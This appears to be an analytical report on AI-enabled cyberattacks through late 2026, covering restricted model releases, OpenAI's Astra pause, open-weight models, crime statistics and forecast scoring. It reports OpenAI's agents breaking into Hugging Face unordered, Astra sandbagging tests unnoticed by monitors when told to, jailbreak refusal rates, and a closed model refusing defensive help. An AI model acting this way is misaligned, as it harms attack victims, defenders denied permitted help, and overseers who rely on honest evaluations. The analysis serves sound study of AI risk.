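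The case for holding Mythos Preview back was that software makers needed time to fix the flaws it had found. When Anthropic announced the model, they had fixed almost none of the serious ones, and an attacker with the same model could have searched for them. Firefox's developers made good use of the delay. Some critics suspected that the decision was a marketing exercise, but it gave defenders a useful head start whatever Anthropic's motives were.

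The limited release of Mythos Preview helped those selected for access much more than everyone else. When the makers of a hospital's software find a flaw, the hospital benefits only after it installs the patch. Xiao and colleagues found in June that Mythos Preview could turn some patches into exploits within hours, so releasing many patches at once also gives attackers with a similar model many chances to build exploits.

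Anthropic later replaced the single restricted model with two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives more people access to the model's other abilities, but preventing misuse depends more on the safeguards, because an ordinary criminal who had no access to the restricted model in April can now use Fable and only needs a way round its filters.

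### The Astra pause

OpenAI had a written rule for its most dangerous models, which it first had to apply in August 2026. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra, including tests, that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, limited network access and constant monitoring. Work that already met them continued.

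OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on the company's newest models meant for release. The halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face and wasn't a response to Astra's test results. At that point, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first suspecting that the model was Critical.

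It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its rule to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, the company had not specified any in April 2025. In August it wrote the missing standard while some development continued. OpenAI could reply that Astra was only a suspected case then, and that the rule allows work that meets the new controls. But in February the same degree of doubt had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI also decided for itself that the new controls were good enough, and it announced that it would revise the framework.

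The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of known browser bugs. Mythos Preview had reached full control in fewer than half of the cases on the same set. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious bugs disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Specialists also had it attack a well-defended browser and an operating system, and it built complete exploits for both. That is fewer than the "many" critical systems in the rating's definition. AISI's Zero Energy results, published in December, gave some outside support for the rating.

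The safeguards had improved as well. In a test where people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the model's training, OpenAI added filters and account checks, and restricted the most advanced hacking features to approved testers. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none.

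OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when Astra was instructed to do badly on tests, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had no evidence that the model did this unprompted, and Astra's high scores suggest that it didn't hold back much. But a low score from a model with this ability would be poor evidence that it was safe.

The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying action. At Hugging Face, one agent's method of extracting data had spread to hundreds of others within hours, so an alert within 30 minutes would have been soon enough to limit the damage but perhaps not to prevent it. By 18 November the company said it was training models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according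 to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

### How much time a delay buys

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model, so nobody can apply them to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, close to AISI's earlier estimate.

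| Closed model | Announced or released | Comparable open-weight model, if the lag holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | October or November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | March or April 2027 |

These dates are rough, because an average lag can be wrong by months for any particular model. They are also estimates of when attackers could get the ability, not when they would use it. But the lag limits what a company gains by holding a model back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that there was an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar models from outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

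In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking ability becomes widely available. In the accompanying blueprint, OpenAI describes the defenders' advantage as "potentially temporary" and asks governments to pay to fix decades-old problems. Six months is plenty of time to patch a browser but very little for a water company whose controllers no longer get updates.

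Developers of open-weight models can try to make them less dangerous before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October and whose weights it published on 4 November. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement evidently came from something other than the removed material, probably better programming and reasoning, which is also how Carlini and colleagues explained the abilities of Mythos Preview. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the product. Because anyone can alter an open-weight model, a determined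 group could also train it further on the missing material, which is not hard to find. Moonshot's measure may still deter people who lack the skill or patience to do so.

### The dispute over open-weight models

People who want to restrict such models point out that a release can't be undone. If one of Anthropic's filters is weak, the company can replace it the same day, but Moonshot can't fix copies of its models on other people's machines. Attackers have noticed this, and both of the autumn's large agent campaigns apparently ran partly on DeepSeek's models.

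Supporters of open models have a good example in Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, so its staff turned to an open one. Such refusals are hard to avoid entirely because investigators have to ask about the same exploits and stolen passwords as attackers. OpenAI warned in September that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Victims can also run an open model on their own computers, which lets them study an attack without sending confidential records to another company.

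Keeping models closed has not guaranteed safety either. In 2025, Anthropic caught an extortionist and Chinese spies using Claude, which is a closed model.

The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights of the most capable models, because a closed model with the right permissions could have done the same job. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer such permissions to organisations they have checked. But a company has to arrange this before it is attacked, and the small organisations that most need help are the least likely to have done so.

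Restricting open-weight models would also require countries to agree, because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If an American developer stopped publishing its weights, attackers could still download the Chinese models. Google's policy allows the company to publish the weights of a model that has passed its danger threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

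## Measured losses, and why they lag behind what AI can do

Losses from cybercrime have grown a lot since 2022, but they grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT, and ransomware gangs seem to have earned no more in 2025 than in 2021. If AI had already made cyberattacks much more damaging, yearly cybercrime statistics should show it.

### The yearly figures

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before | Ransomware payments worldwide |
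|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | $983 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | $567 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $892 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $820 million |

The loss figures come from complaints to the FBI, and the ransomware payment figures are estimates by the tracing firm Chainalysis. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* covers the years to 2023, and Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) covers the last two.

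Fraud made up 85% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so a large increase in break-ins would barely change the total. Even within fraud, the pattern doesn't point clearly to AI. Losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, to $3.05 billion, even though fluent writing ought to help a lot with this kind of fraud. Losses from investment fraud rose by 89%. Chatbots may well have contributed, since investment fraud takes long conversations, but the complaints don't show how much.

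Chainalysis raises its ransomware totals as it links more payments to gangs. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million. Its first estimate for 2025 was almost the same, but it expects the 2025 total to rise to around $900 million. The fall reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* may therefore disappear. A separate US Treasury count based on banks' reports also peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023, up 77% on 2022, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025).

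Insurance claims are a poorer guide to the trend because an insurer's total rises when it sells more policies and falls when it tightens their terms, even if attacks don't change. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Martin Hinton, 2026) reports on the clients of a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, many of whom have insurance. In the third quarter of 2025, half of 18 clients paid an average of $240,000. A year later, about six of 29 paid an average of $321,000. Payments totaled about $2 million in both quarters, but these are far too few cases to establish a trend.

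The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is hard to sum up in one yearly figure, because attackers often exploit a flaw before it is disclosed. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk (2026) tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, following them until late October 2026. The table covers only the flaws that attackers exploited.

| Maker of the software | Already under attack when published | Median days from publication to first evidence of an attack |
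|---|---|---|
| 13 firms that later got early access to Mythos Preview | 57% | 0 |
| 26 other large firms outside China | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 25% | 175 |
| All others | 41% | 17 |

The 175 days probably reflect late detection more than slow attackers, because many of the Chinese products are routers and cameras. These medians cover the whole period, so they don't show whether attackers sped up. Google's count of exploited flaws, described earlier, is better evidence that they did.

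### Why none of these figures isolates AI's share

Attackers rarely reveal what tools they used, and victims usually can't tell. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, of which 16 mentioned AI, and those 16 reported no losses. This is a poor measure of the real harm, because the organisations that an extortionist robbed with Claude's help that year would have had little way of knowing that AI was involved.

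CyberScoop pointed out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. Those who do often leave out most of the cost. The FBI put ransomware losses in 2025 at $32 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. That figure normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims give no figure, so the FBI calls it "artificially low".

Counting ransom payments leaves out the same costs. The casino company MGM Resorts paid no ransom after an attack but estimated its damage at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Chainalysis cites an estimate of $2.5 billion for the wider economic damage from the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, about three times the total ransoms it traced worldwide that year.

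Governments could collect better evidence, but few are set up to do so. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

Even complete reports wouldn't show what losses would have been without AI. If losses reported to the FBI would otherwise have stayed at their 2022 level, AI could be responsible for as much as $10.6 billion of the 2025 total. If they would have kept growing by about 57% a year, as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure, and AI would appear to have prevented crime. The right assumption is somewhere between these two, but the data don't show where.

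Part of the lag is also a delay in the statistics. The annual figures stop in December 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For 2026 there are only partial counts of ransomware victims, mostly from the websites where gangs name them. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims in the first half of the year, 45% more than a year earlier. Chainalysis had reported a 50% rise in claimed victims for 2025, so growth had not sped up by June.

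### Methods that already worked

The simplest explanation for the lag is that attackers didn't need anything better. The security firm Sophos surveyed 2,158 technology and security managers whose organisations had suffered ransomware in the previous 12 months. Half of the attacks began with malicious emails or phishing, and another 23% with compromised login details. Only 18% began with exploited flaws, down from 32% a year earlier, even though AI was getting much better at finding flaws, the ability that caused the most alarm in 2026. AI may still have played a part in these attacks, for example by writing some of the emails.

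*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by the extortion-response firm Coveware, describes gangs that look up senior lawyers on their firms' websites, then email and phone them until one makes a mistake. The method plainly works, and because that lawyer's laptop holds enough confidential material for extortion, the gang doesn't need to exploit a flaw or spread through the network. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of the 100 law firms in a leading American ranking. That forecast may be too high, because Coveware sells help with such attacks and admits that it is trying to frighten its readers.

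Buying access to hacked networks has also become cheap. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others. The crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, although access with administrator powers still costs much more. Chainalysis traced $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs took in, so the gangs would save little if AI made bought access free. However, many gangs break in themselves, and the $14 million doesn't include that work.

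Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in price partly to AI-assisted tools and partly to a glut of stolen login details. AI may therefore have already changed this market a good deal without visibly affecting losses.

### Getting paid

Extortionists earn money from a break-in only if the victim pays, and a shrinking share of victims do. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures for the share who paid: 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and just under 29% in 2025. The last drop looks exaggerated. Arete, a firm that responds to ransomware attacks, told Chainalysis that several gangs had padded their victim lists with old victims or other gangs' victims, which lowers the apparent share who paid.

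Other evidence still suggests that most victims now refuse to pay. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that 69% of ransomware victims had not paid. Arete attributes this trend to better backups and security software that stops gangs before they finish. Chainalysis also points to pressure from regulators and police action against the gangs and the services they use.

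The CL0P gang's experience suggests that cheaper exploits wouldn't have changed this much. In early 2021 it used a zero-day, reportedly bought for a few hundred thousand dollars, to steal data from more than 100 organisations that used Accellion software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of them paid, which probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars. Many companies at the time saw payment as a practical way to resolve the problem.

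CL0P has since repeated the method four times, most recently against users of Oracle's business software in late 2025, but Coveware argues that it no longer works as well. An AI model that found such a flaw for $20,000, the cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, would have saved the gang little compared with its earnings from the first campaign, and would not have made companies more willing to pay for a promise not to publish their stolen data.

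Laundering the money seems much less of an obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reported an estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about a hundred times the year's ransom payments. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reported that North Korea took about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year, and that Chainalysis remarked on how effectively the country launders the proceeds.

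Bank transfers are riskier for criminals because banks can freeze the money. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to stop transfers in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58% of the money involved. The frozen money was only about 3% of all reported losses. Victims have to act quickly for a freeze to work, and more than half of the losses involved cryptocurrency.

The difficulty of getting paid is therefore a good explanation for why ransomware income has stayed flat while the number of victims has grown. It explains much less about fraud, where victims send the money themselves, and nothing about spying or sabotage.

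### How quickly attackers take up AI

There is little good evidence on how quickly professional gangs have adopted AI. In mid-2025 researchers saw ransomware groups experimenting with AI to negotiate with victims, according to Chainalysis. Arete reported that in the first half of 2026 groups appeared to be using AI more to search stolen data for material to use for extortion. The criminal Anthropic described in August 2025 had already done this. That suggests a delay of perhaps a year between the first known use and wider use, though Arete could only infer what the gangs were doing.

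Gangs that waited to adopt AI probably lost little. Before April 2026, no model could finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and older methods still made money. Adoption also seems to have been fast once somebody had packaged the technology. The NCSC noticed a rise in attacks using ready-made agent systems that began only five months after Mythos Preview. Adoption may therefore have been slow more because there was little worth adopting than because of caution or habit.

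### Defenders with early access

Defenders may also be using AI to fix flaws before attackers find them. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tested this using Project Glasswing, which gave organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The study compares 13 participants, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the project's launch in April 2026. None of the Chinese firms could have joined, because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models.

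The method compares how much each group changed. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide rise in the search for flaws, cancels out. The remaining difference measures the effect of access if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk checked this assumption by treating the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, and found no effect at that date.

Firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than if they had followed the Chinese trend, or about 36 extra a month per firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. The increase was greatest for flaws that allow serious damage. The firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before. Flaws publicly credited to their own staff rose from about four a month per firm to 32.

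Access also changed where independent researchers looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on these firms' software reported 57% fewer there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies that didn't have the model.

The size of the increase depends on the comparison. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, but Mosk had to end that comparison in May, before Anthropic gave more companies access. The Chinese firms had also lacked Anthropic's earlier models. When Mosk separated out the period after the release of Opus 4.6 in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%.

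Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to the large firms outside China. The 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

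More disclosures could account for most of the fall in the share of published flaws that attackers exploit. If the firms went from publishing 1,000 flaws in a given period to 2,200, an increase of 120%, and attackers exploited the same number as before, the share would fall by about 55%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Exploited within a month | 14 | 14 |
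| Share exploited | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The share falls by about 0.8 points, although customers face just as many attacks. A fall of 0.9 points would mean 11 exploited flaws instead of 14. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The falling share is therefore very weak evidence that AI is preventing attacks. Mosk also attributes the fall to dilution and calls it "suggestive rather than established". The share of zero-days would have fallen anyway, because firms often learn of a zero-day from an attack, while the flaws they find by scanning their own code are usually ones nobody was exploiting.

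The unchanged number of exploited flaws is more useful. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so a surge in disclosures might have caused more attacks, but Mosk found no sign that it had. A standard scoring system rated the extra flaws just as likely to attract attackers as earlier ones. But exploited flaws are so rare that the study can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

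Anthropic chose the firms, which are among the world's largest software makers. A small company with the same access might not have enough staff to check and fix what the model found. Even the large firms may have a backlog. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

The Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. Investigators detect attacks on the Chinese firms' products so late that only eight of their flaws counted as exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the firms with access.

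Mosk could see when a firm released a patch but not whether its customers installed it. Finding a flaw does not protect computers that remain unpatched, and they may become less safe once attackers have studied the patch. The study also covered a period when defenders had the new tool, Mythos Preview, and attackers did not. Project Glasswing cannot explain why losses lagged behind AI's capabilities before April 2026, and it does not protect people from phone scams that don't depend on software flaws.

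## Dated forecasts compared with events

Loss figures can't show how much of the harm AI caused, but dated forecasts can be checked against events. Some people who warned about AI and cyberattacks gave dates, and a few also gave probabilities. Some of these forecasts overestimated the threat and others underestimated it. Whether several of them were right depends on the meaning of one or two words.

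### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, someone has to specify the event, the deadline, the probability, and the evidence that would settle whether it happened, ideally in advance. "AI will make cyberattacks worse" includes none of these. An example that covers all four fairly well is "There is a 70% chance that a government will blame AI agents for a power cut by the end of 2027."

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

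Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. But a single score is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who correctly gives events a 30% chance will score poorly on about three in ten of them.

### The BlackBerry survey

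In January 2023, BlackBerry, a former phone maker that was by then selling security software, surveyed 1,500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in North America, Britain and Australia. *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) reported that 51% predicted a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year, and 78% predicted one within two years.

The deadlines are clear, but the probability isn't, because 51% is the share of people who agreed, not the chance they gave the attack. Suppose people agreed whenever they thought the attack more likely than not. If those who agreed put the chance just above 50% and everyone else put it at zero, the group's average was about 25%. If those who agreed were certain and everyone else put the chance just below 50%, the average was about 75%. The group's Brier score could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.56, whether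 or not the attack happened.

The claim was also vague, because BlackBerry didn't define "successful" or say who had to credit ChatGPT with the attack. Journalists then made the prediction sound stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Leaders Reveal Cyber Fears Around ChatGPT* put the chatbot "at the heart of" the attack. Digital Trends' *Experts fear ChatGPT will soon be used in devastating cyberattacks* described ChatGPT as "responsible for" an attack, and its headline added "devastating", which was not part of the prediction.

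One case arguably met the one-year deadline. In December 2023 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that police had arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou. The suspects admitted using ChatGPT to improve their ransomware. The prediction came true about a month before the deadline if ChatGPT only had to help with an attack, but this case probably doesn't count if ChatGPT had to make the attack possible, because the suspects also found a way in, planted the ransomware and demanded the money.

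The criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations fits the stronger reading much better. But Anthropic disclosed that case in August 2025, seven months after even the two-year deadline, and it involved a different company's model.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents thought states might already be using ChatGPT maliciously. Among the 500 British respondents the figure was 76%, according to Information Security Buzz. A year later Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that five state-backed groups had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and coding. That supports the suspicion, though it doesn't show that the groups had started by January 2023.

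### Britain's assessment of January 2024

The NCSC made a much more careful forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, which estimated how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years. Its scale rose from minimal to moderate, then "uplift", then "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone means more than moderate.

| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
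|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Spread through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Theft of data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Most of these forecasts estimate size, not probability, so the Brier score doesn't apply to them. They can still be compared with what happened by January 2026.

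The estimates for research and phishing were largely accurate. By the end of 2024, AI could research a target and write a tailored email without help, and workers in scam compounds were using ChatGPT every day. The NCSC also correctly expected attackers to use AI to identify valuable stolen data. The 2025 extortionist had Claude read victims' financial records to decide how much to demand.

The estimates for malware look about right too. OpenAI and Google repeatedly found that attackers worked faster with AI but did nothing new. The best evidence that AI helps beginners is the ransomware seller in Britain who apparently couldn't have written the core of the program without Claude. RAND's trial, which ended the same month as the NCSC's two-year forecast period, found that beginners did somewhat better with AI on the easiest attack chain, though the difference could have been due to chance.

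The estimates for spreading through a network were the least accurate. In the last months of the period, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to explore victims' systems and try stolen passwords. People still approved the main steps, but the estimate of "minimal" looks too low.

The NCSC also judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. It added that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. That is a poor test, because attacks can increase for other reasons. The NCSC may have been right that AI made attacks worse, but the yearly figures can't show whether it did.

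In its forecast, the NCSC assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". It warned that such a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence.

The NCSC's assumption held for the full two years, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about ten weeks after they ended. The model brought a jump in exploit-writing that turned out to matter, although it was much smaller than the breakthrough the NCSC had been watching for and did not clearly meet the agency's definition.

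The jump was also quite specific at first. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, written after the announcement, noted that other frontier models could also find flaws, but that turning these into working exploits was not automated. The title of the British agency's blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, shows how far the agency's view had moved by December 2026.

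### "Unlikely to 2027"

The NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. Tech Monitor reported that the minister Pat McFadden called it a declassified intelligence assessment. It drew partly on classified information, so outsiders can check the forecasts but not all the evidence behind them.

British intelligence analysts use set terms for probability, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a range for each. The ranges are approximate, but they make it possible to calculate a Brier score for each outcome.

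| Term | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 0.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Likely | 55–75% | 0.06–0.20 | 0.30–0.56 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.25–0.36 | 0.16–0.25 |
| **Unlikely** | **25–35%** | **0.42–0.56** | **0.06–0.12** |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.01–0.04 |
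| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00 |

The NCSC's most important judgement was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027", which means a probability of roughly 30%. The forecast will score fairly well if no such attacks occur in that period, and worse than a 50% forecast if they do.

Four events could be relevant.

| Event | What people did after the start | How advanced it was |
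|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Approved four to six steps in each campaign | Familiar tools, well-known targets |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nothing, and nobody had ordered the attack | Full control of at least one server at a real company |
| Attacks on more than 1,200 websites, autumn 2026 | Apparently little, after brief instructions | Mostly ordinary weaknesses, with some persistent detective work |
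| AISI's Zero Energy test, December 2026 | Nothing | A hardened network, but nobody defending it |

The 2025 campaign was not "fully automated", because people approved the important steps. The website attacks came much closer to full automation, but they may not count as "advanced", and may not count as "end-to-end" if many of the break-ins went no further than the website.

Among attacks on real organisations, the Hugging Face break-in comes closest to what was forecast. But the agents that carried it out ran on OpenAI's own computers with reduced safeguards, and no criminal or spy could have used them.

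Zero Energy was a test, but the NCSC wrote about the "development" of such attacks. The literal meaning of that word could include building the ability in a laboratory. If it does, the event has probably happened, and the forecast scores 0.42 to 0.56.

The NCSC seems to have had real attackers in mind, because it wrote in its next sentence that skilled ones would "need to remain in the loop". If only hostile attacks on well-defended organisations count, no clear public case exists so far, and the forecast would score 0.06 to 0.12 if that doesn't change before the deadline. The deadline is also uncertain, because "to 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than a month away, or the end of it.

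The narrower reading seems closer to what the NCSC meant. Even so, the agency underestimated how fast the ability would arrive. It expected that in the near term only highly capable states with money, expertise and good data could use AI to the full in advanced operations. About 17 months later, one hacker with about $5,000 was running agents against more than 1,200 websites. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely", but that is consistent with nearly any outcome.

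Several of its other judgements are easier to check.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | 95–100% | Happened |
| The most significant development will be in finding and exploiting flaws | 80–90% | Happened |
| AI will increase attacks by improving old methods, not by creating new ones | 80–90% | Mostly right so far |
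| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | 0–5% | Hasn't happened |

The second of these was the agency's best forecast. In May 2025, phishing was still the best-documented criminal use of AI, and the exploit-writing abilities of Mythos Preview were 11 months away. The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 also give the third some support. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

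If all four count as correct, the average Brier score for them and the disputed forecast, using the middle of each range, is 0.03 or 0.11, depending on how the dispute is settled. Both are much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But the average somewhat overstates the NCSC's skill, because some of the judgements were safe. For example, it was very likely that AI would help someone exploit known flaws within two years.

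### The British paper of 2023

The British government had made a similar forecast about automated hacking in late October 2023, a week before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers presented the work as a discussion paper, not official policy, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms*. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* said the paper drew partly on intelligence assessments.

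*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". This was correct whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of the year, because people still had to approve the main steps of the most automated campaign known that year. The forecast again scores 0.06 to 0.12. "Highly unlikely" would also have been correct and would have scored better, at 0.01 to 0.04.

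The paper was also right that open models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. It predicted, without giving a probability, that criminals would have less success using AI to create new malware than using it in areas such as fraud. That prediction fits the evidence from criminal forums.

The government also thought AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that had been beyond them, a judgement that looks too alarming. It probably came true in fraud, since people could now write convincingly in languages they didn't speak, but there was very little sign of it in hacking by the start of 2025. The best later example is again the ransomware seller in Britain.

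If the forecast covered only hacking and had a deadline of January 2025, it would score between 0.90 and 1.00, close to the worst possible score. If fraud also counts, it scores almost zero. The document's forecast about beginners may therefore have been badly overconfident, although its forecast about full automation was rather cautious.

### The International AI Safety Reports

The International AI Safety Reports are harder to score because they mostly describe the evidence available at the time. An interim edition in May 2024 found no substantial evidence yet that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated hacking. The first full edition, in January 2025, described the risk from attackers' use of AI as growing but still limited. The February 2026 edition noted a real attack in which people stepped in only for important decisions, but said nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

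According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the 2026 edition found increasing concern about cyberattacks, among other dangers. Increasing concern can't be checked against later events as a forecast can.

Each edition reasonably described the public evidence when it appeared, but the 2026 edition quickly went out of date as a guide to the year ahead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later, and by the autumn agents were breaking into companies with few instructions. Anyone who took "not yet reported" to mean "not likely soon" would have been badly wrong, but the report's experts had not made that forecast.

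### Forecasts by researchers

The least successful early forecast came from a Black Hat survey, cited by Brundage and colleagues in 2018, in which 62% of security professionals expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. The public evidence suggests that this majority was years too early. Like the BlackBerry figure, the 62% is a share of respondents rather than a probability, so it has no Brier score.

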